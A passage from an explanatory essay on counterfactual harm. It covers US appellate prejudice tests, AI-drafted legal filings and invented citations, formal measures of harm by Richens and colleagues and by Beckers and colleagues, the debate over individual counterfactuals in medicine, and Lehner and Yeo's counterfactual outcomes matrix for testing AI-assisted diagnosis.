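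In a separate opinion in *Dominguez Benitez*, Justice Antonin Scalia counted four different standards for deciding whether the outcome of a trial would have changed, and doubted that any mind could grasp the gradations between them. He wrote that applying them to events that never happened was "not factfinding, but closer to divination". He would have kept only the standards "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "more likely than not".

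The court's own remarks give Scalia some support. In *Strickland*, the majority expected the difference between a reasonable probability and proof on the balance of probabilities to matter "only in the rarest case". If so, who bears the burden of proof is probably more important than the exact threshold. But Scalia's solution would leave no intermediate standard for a defendant with a 30% chance of a better result, who has lost something substantial but cannot show that he would probably have won.

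### A different result or an influence on the decision

An error can influence a decision without changing the result. Suppose the jurors in the burglary case took the faulty transcript as a confession and convicted the defendant without discussing the watch. With a correct transcript, they would have discussed the watch and convicted him because of it. This is preemption, as in the case of the heart attack and the cannonball.

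The tests treat this situation differently. Under *Kotteakos*, the issue is the error's effect on the jury's decision, not whether the jurors were right. An appeal judge who is sure the defendant is guilty should therefore still ask how the error affected "the minds of other men". The opinion describes this distinction as easy to ignore when the record strongly suggests guilt. *Chapman* similarly requires proof that the error did not contribute to the verdict the jury actually reached. But under *Strickland*, the defendant has to show a reasonable probability that the result would have been different, and the watch would have prevented a different result.

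The distinction is less clear in practice because jurors deliberate in private. Judges usually have to infer an error's influence from the strength of the other evidence, which they also use to predict the result without the error. Under either approach, an error that would seem important in a close case will seem trivial when the other evidence is overwhelming.

*Strickland* also differs from the philosophers' counterfactual because judges applying it have to imagine a decision-maker who applies the law reasonably, conscientiously and impartially, and ignore any peculiarities of the real one. Suppose a judge always spares defendants whose lawyers produce a psychiatric report, however weak, and a lawyer fails to get one. In the closest world without that mistake, the client lives, so on the counterfactual comparative account the lawyer did the client grave harm. But a defendant has no right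 to "the luck of a lawless decisionmaker", so if a reasonable judge would have imposed the death penalty even with the report, the client has suffered no prejudice in law.

For guilty pleas, the court asks what the actual defendant would have done. In *Dominguez Benitez*, the defendant could have withdrawn his plea if it was sufficiently likely that he would have gone to trial without the error, even if that choice would have been foolish. It makes sense to treat defendants differently from judges here, because a defendant is entitled to decide for himself whether to plead guilty but isn't entitled to a judge whose habits happen to favor him.

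### Errors that require no proof of effect

Some errors, which US courts call structural errors, lead to a new trial without proof that they changed the result, at least if the defence objected in time. The list in *Marcus* includes a complete lack of a lawyer, a biased judge, a refusal to let defendants represent themselves, an unjustified closure of the courtroom to the public, and a faulty explanation to the jury of "reasonable doubt". The court describes these as a very limited class of errors that affect the framework of the trial. It has not decided whether they automatically meet the plain-error requirement of an effect on substantial rights.

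One reason for the rule is that the effect of such an error is hard to estimate. Judges can work out what difference a faulty transcript made by imagining the same trial with the correct one. But if the defendant had no lawyer, having one could have changed almost everything, including the witnesses, the questions and the decision to go to trial. The trial record helps little because it shows only what happened without a lawyer.

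Courts also presume prejudice when it is so likely that investigating each case is not worth the effort. In *Strickland*, the justices gave this reason for presuming prejudice when a defendant has no lawyer at all, and added that such violations are easy to identify and easy for the state to prevent. When a lawyer has a conflict of interest, courts presume prejudice only if the defendant shows that the lawyer actively represented conflicting interests and that the conflict adversely affected the lawyer's work.

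Neither reason fully explains why defendants have a right to represent themselves. Most would do better with a lawyer, so a court that looked only at the result would probably find no harm in a judge forcing one on them. The right makes sense only if defendants have an interest in conducting their own defence whether or not it helps them win.

The Supreme Court has changed which errors can never be harmless. In 1967, a footnote in *Chapman* gave the use of a coerced confession as an example of an error that could never be harmless. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Court decided that this error could be harmless, according to the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*. Fulminante still won, partly because nobody could say beyond a reasonable doubt that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the confession.

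### Marshall's dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in his *Strickland* dissent that defendants whose lawyers failed to meet the constitutional standard should get a new trial whether or not they could show any effect on the result.

Marshall gave two independent reasons. One was that judges reading a record afterwards often cannot tell what a good lawyer would have achieved. Cases that look unanswerable on paper sometimes fail under skilful cross-examination. The lawyer's incompetence may also have kept evidence of the harm it caused out of the record. If a lawyer never looked for a witness, for example, the record won't show what the witness would have said. Marshall thought it "senseless" to make the defendant prove prejudice in these conditions.

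His other reason was that the right to a competent lawyer both protects innocent people from conviction and ensures that the state convicts people only through fair procedures. Even a plainly guilty defendant is entitled to a lawyer who argues for him. In Feinberg's terms, Marshall argued that a bad defence can wrong a defendant without harming him.

The majority answered that lawyers' errors vary endlessly and are as likely to be harmless as harmful. It added that the government cannot prevent them, and that routine inquiries into lawyers' work would lead to a second trial, of the lawyer, after every conviction. These are good reasons not to order a new trial after every lapse, but weaker reasons to make a defendant who has proved incompetence also prove that it affected the result. The court could have required the prosecution to show that the incompetence was harmless, as it does for violations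 by the state. That would have addressed much of Marshall's concern about missing evidence without making reversal automatic, though prosecutors would then have had to answer for mistakes they did not make.

### An AI-written closing argument

In *United States v. Michel* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Columbia applied the *Strickland* test to a lawyer's use of generative AI. A jury had convicted Prakazrel Michel, a member of the hip-hop group the Fugees, on ten counts involving a scheme to pass a foreign financier's money to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, secret lobbying for the financier and the Chinese government, and witness tampering. Michel asked for a new trial, complaining, among many other things, that his lawyer, David Kenner, had used an experimental AI program to write the defense's closing argument.

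The judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the program had generated one portion of the speech. Michel's team had instructed it to write a powerful, emotional closing argument that included lyrics from "Ghetto Supastar". The program's text also quoted a line from a Puff Daddy song, which Kenner misattributed in front of the jury. A member of the team testified that they had used the program as a "helper tool" to make sure they missed nothing.

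Michel argued that the speech was full of frivolous arguments, mixed up the different schemes and left out weaknesses in the prosecution's case. The judge rejected the claim, holding that he had not shown prejudice, according to the ABA Journal's *Despite lyrics mistake by AI, lawyer wasn't ineffective for using tech*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fugees Rapper Pras Michel Not Entitled to New Trial* quotes her as saying that he had not explained how the mistaken song attribution undermined his case. ABC News's *Judge rejects claims that generative AI tanked political conspiracy case* reports that she found some validity in some of his complaints about Kenner, but found that they did not outweigh the evidence against him. In November 2025 she sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and his lawyer said that he would appeal.

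The ruling on the song is hard to fault, because naming the right artist would have changed nothing important to the jury. The AI-generated text had a more serious weakness, which was that it described the prosecution's case as inconsistent and lacking "concrete evidence" without naming a single witness, exhibit or charge. Assessing the effect of relying on the program requires comparing the speech with one a competent lawyer would have written, not with the same speech with the artist's name corrected.

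Even that comparison probably favours the prosecution. The government called 19 witnesses, including two who had taken part in the schemes and seven who had received money from Michel for the campaign. The judge also relied heavily on Michel's own testimony that he had given people money to donate in their names. But Michel also complained that Kenner had not prepared him to testify. If that was true, Kenner's errors may have produced some of the evidence that made them look harmless, which is the difficulty Marshall described. The other witnesses' testimony largely matched Michel's, which limits how much this could have mattered.

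### Invented citations

Lawyers have also submitted many filings containing court decisions or quotations that AI systems had invented. These errors often don't affect the result, because somebody finds them before the judge rules. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one side's opening brief were fabricated. It fined the lawyer $10,000 and decided the appeal against his client, relying on real law. The court awarded nothing to the other side's lawyers, partly because they had not noticed the fabrications either.

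The court could impose the fine without finding that the fake quotations had changed anything. Lawyers have a duty to check what they submit, and breaching it wastes the court's time even if the outcome is the same. Prosecutors have made such mistakes too. In 2025 the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor's use of AI had led to an inaccurate citation in a filing, which the office then withdrew. A court can punish this conduct without reopening a conviction, and a defendant who wants the conviction reopened is still subject to the rules on prejudice.

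An invented citation is a more serious problem when it reaches a court's order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge had refused to reopen a divorce in an order that cited two invented cases and that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The trial judge might have reached the same decision using real cases, but the wife was entitled to a decision based on existing law, and she could hardly challenge the reasoning of cases that did not exist.

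Two federal judges acknowledged in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft faulty rulings. One of them, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in education. After the state's lawyers pointed out errors, he issued a corrected order that kept the block. The corrected order is unusually good evidence of how he would have ruled without the errors, because the same judge decided the same issue again. It is still imperfect, because a judge who has already announced a decision may be reluctant to change it.

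### Using these tests outside the courtroom

People who investigate AI errors could settle the burden of proof and the threshold in advance, as courts do. In version A of the missed tumour, the hospital and the vendor hold the system's logs, the radiologist's past results and the record of who looked at the scan. If the patient's family has to prove that she would otherwise have been cured, the hospital benefits from missing logs. Requiring the hospital to prove that the error was harmless would give it a reason to keep the logs, because losing them would weaken its case. Marshall's point about missing evidence applies especially when the party that made the error also decides what to record.

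An error can influence a decision without changing the result. In version B, the radiologist relied on the false report, but she would have missed the tumour without it. An investigator who records only that the outcome would have been the same will overlook her reliance on a false report. Similar reliance could lead her to miss the next patient's tumour, even if she would have found it on her own.

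Courts should arguably treat some AI failures like structural errors. If an agency lets an automated system reject benefit claims without telling people why or allowing them to respond, nobody knows what the claimants would have said. Requiring each claimant to prove they would have succeeded would reward the agency for preventing them from making their case. A new decision with a proper hearing would be fairer and often cheaper than trying to reconstruct the old one.

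Other features of the tests serve purposes specific to trials. Courts demand more from a defendant who objects late because they want lawyers to raise problems while the judge can still fix them. They protect guilty pleas and old verdicts because victims, witnesses and the public need cases to end. These are reasons to be slow to reopen a case, but they don't affect how much an error mattered. For example, a patient's loss from a false report is the same whether the patient discovers it the next day or five years later.

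The imaginary impartial judge in *Strickland* also does not work well for AI errors. An investigator who imagined a reasonable radiologist in place of the one on duty would be comparing the outcome with ordinary professional practice, and would miss the patient's loss if the real radiologist was unusually good.

Courts may also skip the question of whether the lawyer was incompetent. *Strickland* tells judges to dismiss a claim for lack of prejudice whenever that is easier. This saves time, and a court only has to decide what happens to one conviction. But a hospital that closed every inquiry once it found the patient unharmed would never examine version D, in which a second reader caught the mistake. The system would keep making that mistake, including on days when there was no second reader.

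## Putting a number on counterfactual harm

Courts usually ask whether an error changed the result, a yes-or-no question. A program choosing between treatments, or a hospital choosing between AI systems, also needs an estimate of how much harm each option is likely to do. Richens and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2022. Since then, statisticians and computer scientists have argued about whether the formula is right and whether anyone should base decisions on such a number.

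### The formula

The formula gives the harm an action did, once its outcome is known:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action could have led to. The other terms are:

- a: the action taken.
- ā: the default action, with which a is compared.
- x: the context, meaning relevant facts that the action could not affect, such as the patient's age.
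- y: the actual outcome.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y): the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened.
- U: the utility, or how good the result is for the person.
- max{0, …}: the person's loss if the default action would have been better for them, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the patient with the missed tumour lives 2 years after an AI-assisted reading. Investigators think there is a 70% chance that the radiologist alone would have found the tumour, in which case she would have lived 20 years. Otherwise she would still have lived 2. If each year is worth one unit, the harm is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 0 = 12.6 years. In version A the probability is 100% and the harm is 18 years, and in version B both are zero. The same formula covers these cases and the uncertain ones that real investigators face. In an uncertain case the result is an average over the possibilities,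 so this patient actually lost either 18 years or none.

Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To assess an action in advance, one averages harm and benefit over its possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that these averages are related as follows:

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm

In any particular case, the action leaves the person better off than the default would have, worse off, or equally well off. A gain counts as benefit and a loss as harm, so benefit minus harm equals the difference in utility between the action and the default. The same is true of the averages over all cases. Someone who cares only about expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

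### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate. The table shows what happens to 100 patients on each treatment, assuming the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who would not.

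| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recovers, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, so both improve on no treatment by 0.3. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

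The figure of 10 depends on the assumption about which patients have the allergy. If only patients who would have died anyway had it, treatment 2 would do no harm. If only patients who would have recovered anyway had it, treatment 2 would harm 20 in 100. The recovery rate is the same in all three cases, so a trial that measured only recovery could not distinguish them.

The example also illustrates the probability of necessity, which Richens and colleagues take from earlier work by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both happened. Here, it is the probability that the treatment passes the but-for test for a patient who has died. After treatment 2, 20 of the 100 patients die, and 10 of those would have recovered untreated, so the probability of necessity is 10/20, or 50%. For treatment 1 it is 0/20, or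 0%. Expected harm takes all patients into account before treatment, so for treatment 2 it is the 20% risk of death multiplied by 50%, which is 10%.

### Penalising harm

A program that maximises recovery has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for harm from the utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ, called harm aversion, sets the size of the penalty for harm. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. At λ = 1 the program accepts one unit of extra harm only in return for at least two units of extra benefit. In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.

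Penalising harm can lead to different choices from penalising risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into one of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the free $10, however strong the penalty. A penalty strong enough to rule out a large stake also makes cancelling the investment look better than keeping it and adding $10. An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, does not count market losses that Alice would have suffered anyway, and it takes the $10 once λ is above about 12.

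Richens and colleagues also apply the method to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model based on randomised trials. Harm here means worse symptoms than with no drug, and does not include side effects. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. A doctor could cut expected harm by 90% by choosing a dose below the most effective one, while reducing the average effect by only 2%. A 50% cut in expected harm would reduce the average effect by 0.2%.

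These results suggest that the most effective dose can be a poor choice if a slightly smaller one is almost as effective. But the results are percentages of the harm at the most effective dose, so they do not show how many patients that dose makes worse. They also depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have responded without the drug.

### When conditions change

A designer could try to avoid counterfactuals by penalising bad outcomes directly, for example by penalising a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective, because it depends only on the action, the context and the actual outcome. It gives the right answer in the example. But suppose a new strain of the disease reverses the pattern, so that treatment 1 kills some patients who would have recovered and treatment 2 does not, while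 both still have an 80% recovery rate. Even if the program is retrained on new data, it will choose the more harmful treatment, because it still penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily.

An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. Maximising V with a positive λ never favours such an action.

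The theorem requires a choice between the default and at least two other actions. For any two of these, the person must prefer the best outcome of each to the worst outcome of the other. For example, the theorem does not apply if someone would rather die treated than survive untreated. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely. A factual objective might work well for years in a hospital where conditions stay much the same. The guarantee for V also requires the correct causal model after the change, and the two-treatment example shows that recovery rates alone are not enough to identify that model. A program with the wrong model could also penalise the wrong treatment.

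### A rival measure

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023), in *Quantifying Harm*, turned their earlier definition of harm into an amount. Suppose an action caused an outcome with utility u(o) rather than one with utility u(o′), and the default utility is d. The harm compared with that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The total harm is the largest value of this expression across all alternatives, and the default caps the loss. In another tipping example, a restaurant bill is $100 and the usual tip is $20. If the customer has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip, leaving all of it does the waiter no harm, but leaving $1 harms him by the value of the other $4. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although $30 would be better for him.

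Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 2 is more harmful than treatment 1, but they count 20% of patients as harmed by treatment 2 and 16% by treatment 1, compared with 10% and 0% for Richens and colleagues. The 20% are all the patients treatment 2 kills. Half of them would have died of the disease anyway, but they can still count as harmed under Beckers and colleagues' definition, as Batman does in the case of the heart attack and the cannonball. The 16% are patients who die on treatment 1 and would have lived on treatment 2.

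Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment, the usual comparison for a medicine. A patient who dies on it might have lived on treatment 2, but the doctor had no way of knowing that. The 16% is still useful to a researcher developing a test to decide who should get which treatment, but it would be misleading as a warning on the packet.

They also object that Beckers and colleagues allow facts to be held fixed. Suppose a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

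The default utility can also hide harm, as when a thief takes someone's money and a sympathetic colleague gives the victim the same amount. Richens and colleagues add that checking every alternative and every set of facts takes too long in large models, and that their drug model has infinitely many possible doses. Beckers and colleagues reply that many practical cases involve only a few variables, and that the but-for test, which is much quicker to compute, is often enough.

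Beckers and colleagues criticise the formula for using only the but-for test and for comparing an action with a single default action. Richens and colleagues can handle some cases of preemption by counting only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. In one example, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing $2. If one ignores the effect on the other thief, the theft cost Bob $1. In another example, a marksman gives a captive a quick death to save him from being tortured to death. The causal structure is the same, but Richens and colleagues include every path in this case and find no harm. They treat the choice of path, like the choice of default action, as part of the question. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves users without a rule for choosing.

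The complaint is fair, but the default utility gives users similar freedom, because they have to choose it and their choice can also reverse the result. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her, for a utility of 1, or kills her, for a utility of 0. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication does 0.5 units of harm and surgery an expected 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected 0.05. Medication is then less harmful, even though its expected utility is 0.5 and surgery's is 0.9.

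Beckers and colleagues also let users adjust the probabilities to reflect how people treat small risks. They imagine a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Most people would still prefer the faster trip, and treating risks this small as zero gives the same result. This may explain what customers want, but it is a weak reason for a manufacturer to ignore deaths it can predict across millions of trips.

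### What behaviour reveals about an agent's estimate of harm

If an AI system chooses treatment 2, an observer may want to know how much harm the system's internal model predicts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that the observer can use how often each action succeeds to set upper and lower limits on the harm the model could attribute to an action, but can't determine the exact amount from the system's behaviour. The result applies to a system that chooses actions based on a causal model and correctly predicts their effects.

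For treatment 2, the observer sees recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without. The system's estimate of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Two systems could make the same choice and predict the same recovery rate, even if one system's model implies that the treatment kills nobody who would have lived without it and the other's implies that it kills 20 in 100 patients who would have lived without it.

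Behaviour reveals even less about fairness, which here means that the system's model implies a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group, such as a different race or gender. The paper proves that any observed behaviour is compatible with a model that implies no difference. The limits on harm are more informative, but they widen if the system's predictions are only roughly correct or if it pursues a goal other than the one the observer measures. An auditor who needs a precise estimate would have to examine the model itself.

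### Does it matter who is harmed?

Two policies can do the same total harm but distribute it differently. Beckers and colleagues give the example of policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would object more if all 1,000 came from a poor minority than if chance had picked them. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the population's average by a set amount.

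The dispute in medicine is about individuals whom nobody can identify. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They argue that which of these is true matters to patients, even if a policy maker sees no difference. Suppose the drug also temporarily relieves pain. If it has no effect on survival, everyone can safely take it. If it saves some people and kills others, they expect people with mild pain to avoid it and people in unbearable pain to take it despite the risk.

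This example is less persuasive than it looks. On both accounts of how the drug works, a patient who cannot tell which group she belongs to has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes it. If she cares only about survival and pain, she should take it on either account.

Mueller and Pearl's other example is stronger because it adds information about what patients choose. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. A survey finds that 70% of each sex take the drug when they are free to choose. Among the men surveyed, 70% of those who take the drug survive, as do 70% of those who don't. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

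Of every 100 men in the survey, 30 avoid the drug and 21 of them survive. The trial shows that only 21 in 100 men would survive if none took it. Those who avoid it already account for all 21, so the 70 who choose it would all die without it. Of those 70, 49 survive. That is also the number in 100 who would survive if every man took the drug, according to the trial, so the 30 who avoid it would all die if they took it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and would kill 21. The same reasoning shows that it would save 28 women in 100 and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take it, while a man faces a difficult decision.

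### The case against using individual counterfactuals

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor should use everything known about a patient to compare the chances of recovery with and without treatment, then choose the option with the higher chance. If doctors do this for everyone, more patients recover than under any other rule based on the same information.

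A man whose own preference is unknown has a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and a 21% chance without it, so the doctor should treat him. But if the doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that harm counts three times as much as benefit, harm counts for 63 and benefit for 49, so the doctor withholds the drug. If every doctor did this, 21% of such men would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn adapted the calculation from one by Mueller and Pearl that gave harm double weight. At double weight, harm would count for 42, and the doctor would still treat.

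The penalty in V can have the same effect. If only 10% of patients were allergic to treatment 2, its recovery rate would be 90% and it would harm 5% of all patients. With λ = 3, treatment 2 would score 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, below treatment 1's 0.8. The program would choose treatment 1, and 10 more patients in every 100 would die.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about how a patient would have responded to a treatment she did not get. This resembles Wingårdh's objection to counterfactual accounts of harm. They also raise a practical objection, that the calculation for men and women requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kinds of people. Even very similar trials can include different kinds of patients. In an arthritis study called TARGET, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The patients in the two parts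 differed in important ways from the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients taking lumiracoxib.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say that they do not promote either approach, but most of their arguments count against using counterfactuals. They contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which experiments can measure. Interventionist harm occurs when a treatment lowers the expected utility of patients who share the same known characteristics. They write that a policy that limits counterfactual harm will generally mean that "more people will die". Supporters of such a policy may answer that some deaths are worse than others, but, for the reason Holland gave, nobody could check afterwards whether the policy had prevented the worse ones.

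They also question whether "first, do no harm" supports the extra weight. Either giving a treatment that kills the patient or withholding one that would have saved them results in a death. Counting one mistake as worse requires a moral view about acts and omissions, which the maxim does not clearly express. A doctor who chooses one of two treatments with equal average results has met the standard of care, even if that treatment kills some patients who would have lived on the other.

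### Where the dispute stands

Mueller and Pearl replied that a purely interventionist approach can miss harm that a counterfactual analysis would find. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that it misses nothing if it uses the same data. In the example, the survey records what each man wants to do. The drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who would choose it. An ordinary comparison of averages within each group therefore finds the harm and shows who is at risk. If a doctor asks each man what he would choose and follows his preference, 70% will survive. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree about whether the data reveal any harm, provided the trial and survey data can properly be combined.

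That result weakens the claim that doctors need counterfactuals to detect harm, but it does not settle how much weight harm should get. If nobody knows what a man would choose, a doctor who maximises recoveries still treats him, and one who gives harm triple weight still does not. A longer version of the rival measure's paper, also called *Quantifying Harm* (2022), presents Mueller and Pearl's approach as a generalisation of the standard rule, with a weight that corresponds to the λ of Richens and colleagues. If the weight adds nothing to harm, the approach reduces to the standard rule. Sawant and Stensrud's example of a circular ranking is part of the continuing argument. Two 2026 papers, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* and *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, cite the exchange.

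The objection that more people will die is strong when a penalty for harm outweighs a difference in recovery rates, but it does not apply when the rates are equal. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 does not increase the expected number of deaths, and a doctor might reasonably prefer not to cause deaths that the disease would not have caused. But a patient who wants only to survive has no reason to share that preference, because her risk of dying is 20% with either treatment.

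Both sides can also agree that it is useful to know that treatment 2 harms some patients. If researchers developed a test for the allergy, doctors could give treatment 2 to the 80 patients in every 100 who can tolerate it and treatment 1 to the other 20. On the assumptions in the example, 96 would recover instead of 80. Similarly, suppose one AI system finds ten tumours that a hospital's radiologists would have missed and causes them to miss none, while another finds twenty and causes them to miss ten. Each system adds ten tumours to the total found, but the hospital could find more with the second if staff learned which scans to leave to the radiologists.

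## Measuring harmful errors in tests of AI systems

Those two systems would have the same error rate, so a hospital choosing between them would need to know how many tumours each one causes its radiologists to miss. Few tests of AI systems measure that.

### The counterfactual outcomes matrix

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Paul Lehner and Elinor Yeo of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, split each cell of the usual table of right and wrong decisions according to what the clinician would have decided alone. They call the result the counterfactual outcomes matrix. A counterfactual miss is a wrong decision made with the AI that would have been right without it, and a counterfactual hit is the reverse.

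Their illustrative numbers describe clinicians who use an AI system to look for cancer. Out of 100 patients, 20 have cancer.

| | Right with or without the AI | Right only with the AI (counterfactual hit) | Right only without the AI (counterfactual miss) | Wrong with or without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer | 13.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient has no cancer | 55 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

With the AI, the clinicians miss 4 cancers (1 + 3). Without it, they would miss 5.5 (2.5 + 3). False alarms fall from 18 to 16. An ordinary test report would include these totals, which correctly show that the system is an improvement. But one of the 4 patients with a missed cancer would have got the right diagnosis without the AI. The AI also changes the decision for 19.5 of every 100 patients, for a net gain of 3.5 correct decisions.

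In the missed tumour example, versions A and C are counterfactual misses, while in version B the decision is wrong either way. How version D is classified depends on whether testers assess the first report, which is wrong, or the hospital's final decision, which is right. Version C is a miss even though no treatment would have helped that patient, because the matrix counts decisions and not losses. To estimate the harm, testers would also have to include the value of each outcome, as the counterfactual harm formula does.

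### What the totals allow

Suppose testers know only that clinicians miss 4 cancers per 100 cases with the AI and 5.5 without it. Let b be the number they would miss either way. Then

counterfactual misses = 4 − b

counterfactual hits = 5.5 − b

b could be anything from 0 to 4, and for every value the AI prevents 1.5 more misses than it causes. If b is 4, the AI causes no misses and prevents 1.5. If b is 3, the result is Lehner and Yeo's matrix. If b is 0, clinicians using the AI miss 4 cancers they would have found alone and find all 5.5 they would have missed. These totals allow from 0 to 4 counterfactual misses per 100 cases. The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 16 for counterfactual false alarms.

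Suppose clinicians miss A of N cancers with the AI and U of the same N without it. The number of counterfactual misses, meaning cancers missed with the AI that would have been caught without it, is at least the larger of A − U and zero, and at most the smaller of A and N − U. A fall in the miss rate therefore does not by itself prove that the AI caused no misses.

If an AI makes very few errors, though, few of them can be errors that a human would have avoided. Lehner and Yeo cite a 2023 comparison of Cruise driverless taxis with human-driven ride-hail taxis in San Francisco, in which the driverless taxis were at fault in 94% fewer accidents. For every 100 such accidents that human drivers would have had in comparable driving, the driverless taxis would have had 6. A human driver would have avoided at most those 6, while the driverless taxis would have avoided at least 94 of the human drivers'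 100. About a week after the comparison came out, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human-driven car had pushed the pedestrian into it. Lehner and Yeo believe that a human driver would not have made that mistake, but one such accident is compatible with the 94% figure.

Breaking the totals down by type of case can narrow the range. Suppose that 10 of the 20 cancers are small and 10 are large. With the AI, clinicians miss 1 small and 3 large ones, and without it they miss an average of 5 small and 0.5 large ones. The overall totals are still 4 and 5.5, but the AI must have caused at least 2.5 of the misses among large cancers. The range for misses caused by the AI across all cancers is therefore 2.5 to 4 instead of 0 to 4. A hospital with these figures would know that the AI was causing some missed diagnoses, mainly of large cancers.

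### Ways of observing both decisions

Testers can fill in the matrix directly if clinicians record one decision before seeing the AI's output and another afterwards. However, this changes how they use the AI. A radiologist who has already written "clear" may be less willing to change her mind than one who reads the AI's report first. She may also look less carefully if she knows she will see the AI's output later, which would make her unaided decisions seem worse than they really are. The results apply best to hospitals that use AI as a second opinion.

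Lehner and Yeo think it impractical to get both decisions from the same clinician when the AI reports first, because she would have to forget what she had just seen. Researchers can leave several weeks between the two readings, or have different clinicians do them. In both cases, ordinary inconsistency can look like an effect of the AI. Suppose a radiologist finds a certain kind of faint tumour half the time, whatever the AI reports. If she reads each scan once with the AI and once without, she will find the tumour only without the AI on a quarter of the scans, and only with it on another quarter. Testers would record the first quarter as counterfactual misses, although the AI had no effect. To check for this, they could add a second unaided reading and measure how often the two unaided readings disagree.

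Randomly assigning clinicians or patients to AI-assisted or ordinary care avoids these problems and measures the net change under working conditions. But each patient gets only one kind of care, so the trial gives only totals for each group, and the limits derived above apply. Clinicians in the two groups may also learn from each other, which makes the AI's effect look smaller.

The matrix depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. Lehner and Yeo simulated clinicians who accepted the AI's reading whenever it was confident, whether positive or negative, and read the remaining scans unaided. They then simulated a second rule, under which the clinicians ignored every negative reading from the AI. Under this rule the AI cannot cause a missed cancer, because a clinician reads every scan that the AI has not confidently flagged. When the AI and the clinicians disagreed most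 often, the change reduced the benefit to patients by about 15%. A test of the algorithm alone would give the same result for both rules.

### Limiting harm from a shortlist

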